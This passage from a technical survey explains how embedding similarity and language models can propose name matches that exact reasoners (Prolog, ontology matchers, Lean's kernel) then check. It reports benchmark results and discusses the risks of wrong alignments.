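Every model gained from the rules. All the relations come from a fixed vocabulary, so the program can look up each pair exactly, while the language model handles differences in wording. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because Chen and Ma filled gaps in the learned table from the benchmark's own table. Stronger models have come out since, so the first column probably understates what a current model can do alone. An earlier test, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025), found that DeepSeek-R1 did well on small family trees but much worse on larger ones, mainly because it ran out of room to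 finish its answers.

Mohsenvand's results from text show where graded scores help. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters read each story and named a relation for each pair of people mentioned near each other. It got 88.6 percent of the stated relations right, but also gave one for 31 percent of the pairs that had none. When the network treated all these relations as certain, it solved 34.6 percent of the puzzles, barely more than the 33.3 percent the model solved alone. When the network multiplied the model's probabilities along each proof and chose the best proof, it solved 56.5 percent.

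This is the same calculation as in a soft prover that multiplies scores, except that the scores describe how likely each fact is, and relation names match exactly. Further training of the reading step raised the result to 64.6 percent, though partly through a shortcut. The trained version read fewer stated relations correctly than before, and it used some relation names in nonstandard ways that happened to lead to the right answers. Mohsenvand quotes a result of 73.2 percent on the same test for GPT-5 when it is asked directly.

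A simpler experiment shows the gap between reading and chaining most clearly. Mohsenvand gave the 7-billion-parameter model up to 1,000 sentences about who is whose parent, phrased in eight ways, and asked whether one person was another's ancestor. Given one sentence at a time, the model interpreted all but two of 24,192 correctly, but its answers about ancestry were no better than chance on texts of 64 sentences or more. A network that chained together the model's readings answered every question correctly, even with 1,000 sentences.

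This system does use one similarity threshold, treating two mentions as the same person if the cosine of their vectors is above 0.97, a value chosen automatically from a wide gap in the training data. The gap exists because two mentions either have the same full name or don't, so the test is effectively exact matching. There is no comparable gap between grandpaOf and grandmotherOf.

Embeddings can also save time by guiding the search. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses them this way for backward chaining over knowledge bases of 250 to 500 statements. The guided search typically took orders of magnitude fewer steps than an ordinary one. Improved training cut the average number of steps to between 7 and 33 percent of what earlier embeddings had needed, mostly by avoiding a few extremely long searches.

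## Using similarity to propose matches and exact comparison to check them

When embeddings only guide a search, a bad embedding wastes time but can't make an invalid step pass as valid, because the prover still checks every step exactly. A program can handle mismatched names the same way, by using similarity to guess which name in the knowledge base a question refers to, substituting that name, and leaving the proof to ordinary Prolog.

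### Renaming before the proof

No line of the family knowledge base contains grandpaOf, so the question grandpaOf(Q, bart) fails in Prolog. Before giving up, the program can compare the embedding of grandpaOf with those of the predicates that do occur. With the invented similarities from the Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) example, grandfatherOf scores 0.90, fatherOf 0.41 and parentOf 0.30. The program chooses the highest and records its choice:

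```
grandpaOf(X, Y)  →  grandfatherOf(X, Y)      similarity 0.90
```

The question becomes grandfatherOf(Q, bart). Prolog then makes the same nine comparisons as if the person had used the right word, and answers abe. The proof contains no scores. Anyone who doubts the answer can read the one line that connects the two names and delete it if it looks wrong.

The NTP also found, with a score of 0.45, that Homer was Bart's grandpa, by treating Bart as Homer. The program doesn't produce that proof, because it looks for a similar name only when the original is missing from the knowledge base, and this one contains both bart and homer. For the same reason, it never matches fatherOf with motherOf in a knowledge base that has both. Matches can't form chains either, because the program replaces names from the question with names from the knowledge base, which it never replaces.

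A mapping can also hold information that a similarity score can't, such as a change in the order of the arguments:

```
offspringOf(X, Y)  →  parentOf(Y, X)
```

An embedding may suggest that these two names belong together, but a person or another program has to notice that the arguments change places. Someone could have written the resulting rule by hand, and the embedding only saves them from having to think of the pair in advance.

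A language model can make the final choice among proposed matches. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that lets a model load programs into Prolog and run queries. If the model queries a predicate that doesn't exist, the server suggests predicates with similar names. In a test of 400 deduction problems, GPT-4.1 answered 76.2 percent correctly on its own and all of them with Prolog. A model trained for reasoning, o4-mini, got 99.8 percent without Prolog. The test hardly measured how well the server handles mismatched names, because the model wrote each problem's facts, rules and question as a single program and had little chance to use different names for the same thing.

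### Aligning the names in translated text

Names differ far more often when a model translates text without access to the vocabulary it has to match. Suo and Emami (2026) measured this while building a program that grades translations from English into logic. The program uses a prover to compare each translation with a reference formula, so it first has to map the translator's names to those in the reference. It accepts two names as the same in any of these cases:

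- They are identical.
- They have the same base form, like HasWheels and HasWheel.
- One contains the other.
- Their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.6.

Two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, translated 150 sentences from the FOLIO reasoning problems. When the models chose their own names, 71 to 78 percent of the translations contained names that differed from the reference. The alignment step found matches for 59 to 65 percent of the differing names. When Suo and Emami gave GPT-4.1 the list of names to use, every name matched exactly.

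These figures overstate the problem for a system that translates both the rules and the question, since it has at least a chance of using the same names in both. They are a better guide to what happens when someone asks questions in English about an existing knowledge base. A stronger model would probably not help much there, because several names are usually reasonable and the model has no information about which one somebody else chose. The Bell Laboratories experiments found the same thing with people.

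An expert audit of the translations confirmed 29 errors, 14 of which were differences in vocabulary. The earlier studies of naming errors did not include such a count.

A proposed match can be wrong. The containment test would match fatherOf with grandfatherOf, and "safe" with "unsafe". The threshold of 0.6 is also somewhat arbitrary, because Suo and Emami set it during development and didn't tune it on the results. In the invented similarities for the family example, fatherOf and parentOf score 0.61, so this threshold would accept either one as a match for the other.

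When a name that matters has no partner, the program marks its score as unreliable. Without this mark, correct translations with unfamiliar names would be hard to tell from bad ones, because they score 0.29 out of 1 on average and translations with major errors score 0.20. Of the translations it marked, 93 percent had a vocabulary problem. Suo and Emami report an overall accuracy (F1 score) of 0.87 for the mark, which implies that it caught about 82 percent of the translations with such a problem.

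Fixing the vocabulary in advance avoids most of this. Suo and Emami cite work by Andrea Brunello and colleagues, who separate choosing names from writing formulas and find that leading models write formulas with more than 90 percent accuracy when given the names. As with *DatalogBench*, this requires someone who controls the list of names. If the list is too long to show to a model, a program could use embedding similarity to propose the names that a sentence is likely to need, and the model could choose among them.

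### A checker that refuses synonyms

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) treats names much more strictly. Its program checks a model's translation of a sentence without using a reference formula or another language model. A large hand-written grammar of English produces the possible readings of the sentence, and fixed rules turn each reading into a formula. An automated solver then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these formulas.

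For example, "Every student saw a teacher" has two readings, since the students may or may not have seen the same teacher. The program certifies a translation if it is equivalent to either reading. It rejects a translation only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and found none that is equivalent. If the search is incomplete, it abstains.

Before the solver compares two formulas, the program has to align their names. It ignores differences in capitalization and underscores, and it matches a word with its base form, so "saw", "Saw" and "see" count as the same name. It doesn't accept synonyms, change the order of arguments, or split one predicate into two. The mapping must be one-to-one, which prevents two names in the translation from merging into one. Each certificate lists the mappings so that another person can check them.

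Given the sentence "Abe is Bart's grandpa", this checker would reject grandfatherOf(abe, bart), even though the formula captures the meaning, because the name has to come from the word in the sentence, as grandpaOf does. This keeps bad synonyms out of the proof, but a certified question about grandpas still won't match a certified rule about grandfathers unless someone has set up a common vocabulary for the domain or aligns the names afterwards.

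### Matching whole vocabularies

Two organisations that want to combine their knowledge bases have to match thousands of names. The knowledge bases are usually ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list a field's classes and relations and include statements about them. A program can propose matches by similarity, then test them by applying exact logic to these statements.

Suppose one ontology has the classes Father and Mother and a rule that nobody belongs to both. Another has the class Dad. A matching program proposes that Dad equals Father, with confidence 0.9, and that Dad equals Mother, with confidence 0.7. In the merged ontology, every dad would have to be both a father and a mother, so the class Dad could have no members. A reasoner detects this, and the program can drop the less confident match.

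The test finds only errors that cause a contradiction. If the program had proposed just the match between Dad and Mother, the merged ontology might have been consistent. The program could swap fathers and mothers throughout without causing a contradiction, as long as the two ontologies make the same statements about fathers as about mothers. Renaming symbols uniformly keeps every proof valid, so a logical test can't detect a mistake that affects only the names.

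BERTMap, which Yuan He and colleagues published in 2022, was an early system that combined learned similarity with this kind of check. It trained the language model BERT on synonyms from the ontologies, used it to score pairs of terms, and then removed matches that led to contradictions. Many newer systems use embeddings to find a few candidates for each term and a large language model to choose among them. *GenOM* (2025), one of these systems, first has the model write a definition of each term, and it also adds the matches that exact comparison finds.

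Language models are slow and expensive compared with embeddings, so it makes sense to use them only for difficult cases. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to LogMap, a matching program from 2011. LogMap handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the model. One question is whether "alveolus epithelium", in the category "lung epithelium", means the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", in the category "Epithelium". A thousand such questions cost between one and four cents with the small commercial models the researchers tested.

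The results below are from the 2025 round of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a yearly comparison of matching programs (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025, *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025*). Precision is the percentage of proposed matches that were correct, and recall is the percentage of correct matches that the program found.

| Ontologies | Precision, LogMap | Precision, with model | Recall, LogMap | Recall, with model |
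|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | 91.7 | 96.4 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| Diseases (NCIT, DOID) | 84.3 | 93.2 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Genetic and rare diseases (OMIM, ORDO) | 83.4 | 91.6 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Body parts (SNOMED, FMA) | 76.0 | 86.9 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| Tumours (SNOMED, NCIT) | 76.3 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| Drugs (SNOMED, NCIT) | 93.2 | 97.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 |

The model raised precision on every task, by 5 to 11 points, and changed recall very little. But between 2 and 18 percent of the final matches were still wrong. LogMap also removes matches that cause contradictions, so logic probably can't detect most of the remaining errors.

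On the five biomedical tasks after the first row, LogMapBio had the best average rank of the ten systems, without using learned similarity. It can match two terms if both match the same term in another medical ontology. LogMap with the language model came second, followed by BERTMap and a simpler version of BERTMap that relies on exact matching. Medicine has unusually good lists of synonyms, so these results may not carry over to fields without them.

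Matching programs don't always check their results for contradictions. In another part of the evaluation, OAEI (2025) merged ontologies about academic conferences and ran a reasoner on the results. Four of the seven programs had proposed matches that left some classes unable to have any members. One of these classes was Rejected_Paper, which meant that no paper could be rejected.

OAEI also looked for matches that create a new relation between two classes of the same ontology, which can reveal a mistake even when there is no contradiction. All seven programs proposed such matches, including some that connected "record of attendance" with "city". A person still has to check each new relation, because one ontology may correctly fill a gap in the other.

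OAEI ranks the programs by how well their matches agree with a reference list, so developers have little reason to make these checks. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues list three tasks outside biology and medicine in which another program beat LogMap, and none of the three winners removed contradictions. A consistent but slightly incomplete alignment may rank below an inconsistent one with a few more matches, although a prover would need the consistency more than the extra matches.

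Ontology matchers can, in principle, record one-way relations. Each match consists of two terms, a confidence and a relation, which can be "equivalent", "narrower" or "broader". A program could therefore correctly record fatherOf as narrower than parentOf. But finding such relations seems to be much harder than finding synonyms. On the OAEI's Beyond Equivalence task, LogMap came first of three programs with a precision of 22 percent and a recall of 19 percent.

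### Finding lemmas for a proof assistant

The check is much stronger in proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to verify. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a small component called the kernel checks every finished proof. Writing a proof usually requires lemmas, statements already proved. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has far too many lemmas to try them all, and their names often don't resemble the words in the problem.

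*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes using embeddings to select lemmas for a hammer, a tool that tries to finish a proof automatically. A neural network turns the current proof state into a vector and does the same for each available lemma. The program then fetches the k lemmas whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the proof state's vector.

The best value of k was at least 16, because a hammer's success depends far more on having the right lemmas than on avoiding wrong ones. If only two of the sixteen are useful, seven in eight suggestions are wrong. That error rate would ruin a list of synonyms, but here the wrong suggestions only waste time. The prover ignores the lemmas it can't use, and if it used one incorrectly, the kernel would reject the proof.

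Researchers are still working out how to measure the search itself. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) introduces a test in which a program has to find all the lemmas needed to prove each of 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. When several lemmas can do the same job, the test accepts any of them.

Exact word matching also works surprisingly well. *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026), which tests lemma search in a computer-science library for Lean, reports that BM25, the word-matching formula that beat the embedding models on LIMIT, is still strong. Adding evidence from symbol names gives a simple and reliable baseline. This probably works in part because contributors to a library follow common naming conventions, unlike people asking questions in everyday English.

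The kernel's idea of an exact match is itself wider than Prolog's. It accepts two terms as the same if they compute to the same result, so 2 + 2 matches 4. It also replaces names with their definitions. Suppose someone has written:

```
def grandpaOf := grandfatherOf
```

The kernel then treats the two names as interchangeable, without a rule to connect them. It doesn't treat all equal expressions this way, though. Under Lean's definition of addition, n + 0 computes to n for an unknown number n, but 0 + n does not, so a proof has to cite a lemma for 0 + n = n. Exact comparison can therefore allow for different ways of writing the same thing and still give only a match or a failure.

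Premise search is safe because the kernel checks everything similarity contributes. If similarity suggests an irrelevant lemma, the proof doesn't use it, and if the lemma is relevant, someone has already proved it. When similarity is used to align names, Prolog checks that grandfatherOf(Q, bart) follows from the knowledge base, but nothing in the proof checks that "grandpa" means "grandfather". Lean has a similar gap, since the kernel can't check whether a formal theorem expresses what a mathematician meant.

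### Asking a language model whether a fact holds

A prover could query a language model directly about whether an atom is true, instead of aligning names. The model can interpret `grandpaOf(abe, bart)` as English, so `grandpaOf` doesn't have to match any other name. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of work from 2025, develops this idea.

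Their program asks the model two separate questions about each atom, namely whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The pair of answers has four possible values:

| Can verify? | Can refute? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict |
| No | No | Unknown |

In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Allen and colleagues therefore use a logic in which a conflict about one atom doesn't spread to unrelated ones. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so the program asks each question several times and permanently stores the majority answer.

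They prove that reasoning with these answers is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the prover derives a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion holds under every possible table of stored answers that makes the premises true. Completeness means that the prover can derive every conclusion that holds under all those tables. The proof is short because a table of answers is just one way of giving truth values to atoms, and the prover's rules already worked for every such assignment.

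The theorem would therefore hold even if coin tosses had filled the table. Allen and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee covers only what the prover does with the answers, and that the quality of the answers is a matter for experiment. On two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, the larger models scored 0.70 on difficult science questions and 0.74 on short factual ones, where 1 is perfect. Asking a single true-or-false question gave 0.63 and 0.66. The tradeoff was that the models gave no definite verdict on about 41 percent of the questions, more often because their two answers conflicted than because they could neither verify nor refute the statement. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones would probably do better.

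This method also makes names matter again, because renaming can change how a language model interprets an atom. A model might verify grandpaOf(abe, bart) from training data about *The Simpsons*, but it could not verify the same atom renamed as p4(c1, c3). If the knowledge base described a real family with the same first names, the model's answer would be about the wrong people. Allen and colleagues similarly note that a model can assess whether Valium is addictive but not whether "compound7" is. They recommend descriptive names such as CausesLiverDamage instead of hepTox.

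Some names come from programs and have no meaning. A program that learns rules may invent a predicate for "parent" and call it "inv". In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use language models to suggest readable names for such predicates, based on the rules that contain them. Embeddings and language models could then use these names to compare predicates, though a misleading name could lead to wrong matches.

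A model's judgement may be more useful for checking conclusions than for supplying facts. Allen and colleagues wrote a small knowledge base about medicines and deliberately included false rules, such as one that classifies benzodiazepines as nonaddictive. From 228 statements, the program derived 712 more, and GPT-4o judged each of them. It disputed 92 statements, including the claims that Valium and each of the 25 opioids are nonaddictive. Deriving the statements took six milliseconds, while judging them took nearly eight minutes and 4,272 calls to the model.

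The same check could reveal a bad alignment. If a program mapped "sedating" to "nonaddictive", for example, many false conclusions about well-known drugs would follow, and a model could dispute them. But the demonstration used errors that its designers had planted. They didn't measure how many less obvious errors a model would miss, or how often it would dispute a true conclusion.

### When the alignment is wrong

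The main objection to exact reasoning after an inexact alignment is that one bad match can make every later conclusion wrong without lowering confidence in it. The family knowledge base has no predicate motherOf, so Prolog finds no answer to motherOf(Q, homer), which is correct because the knowledge base has no information about Homer's mother. A program that always takes the nearest name might replace motherOf with fatherOf. Prolog would then prove, by valid steps, that Homer's mother is Abe.

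A hand-made table of similarities led to the same false answer earlier, but that answer came with a score of 0.7 as a warning. The objection is right that there is no warning here, and Clark and Katz's experiments give an idea of how much harm this does. They had three small language models translate reasoning problems and passed the results to an exact reasoner. The table shows the percentage of all questions that the reasoner answered correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of its answers that were correct.

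| Benchmark | First translation that runs | Certified if possible | Certified only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5 (85.2) | 79.0 (88.0) | 25.5 (100) |
| RuleTaker | 85.3 (88.4) | 92.8 (96.1) | 70.2 (100) |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1 (98.6) | 87.4 (100) | 56.7 (100) |

With unchecked translations, about one answer in seven was wrong on ProofWriter and one in nine on RuleTaker, although the reasoning was exact. The translation errors included wrong quantifiers and lost negations as well as wrong names. When the reasoner accepted only certified translations, it made no mistakes, but on ProofWriter it answered just a quarter of the questions, because a single uncertified premise was enough to block a problem. When it used uncertified translations only where no certified ones were available, it answered many more questions but made some errors.

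All three benchmarks use simple, program-generated sentences, so a perfect record on them doesn't guarantee one on ordinary text. The check is also strict about synonyms, which alignment is supposed to supply. The practical equivalent for alignment is to abstain unless the best candidate clearly passes a threshold, which will leave some answerable questions unanswered.

Even a carefully chosen threshold would leave some errors. No single mapping or similarity score between stepfatherOf and fatherOf would be right for both the earlier rule about collecting children from school and the one about genes.

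Alignment still limits the damage from wrong mappings, because the risk depends on the number of aligned names, not on the length of the proof. If a proof uses three aligned names and each mapping has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86 percent, whether the proof has five steps or fifty. In a soft prover that makes a new inexact match at every step, the risk grows with the length of the proof.

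The program can also track which answers depend on which mapping. It can print the mapping beside the answer, as in "abe, assuming that motherOf means fatherOf", which almost any reader would reject at once. If someone then deletes the mapping, the program can withdraw every conclusion that used it and keep the rest. If the program kept the similarity score, it can attach the score to the assumption, so that the uncertainty of the match isn't lost during exact reasoning.
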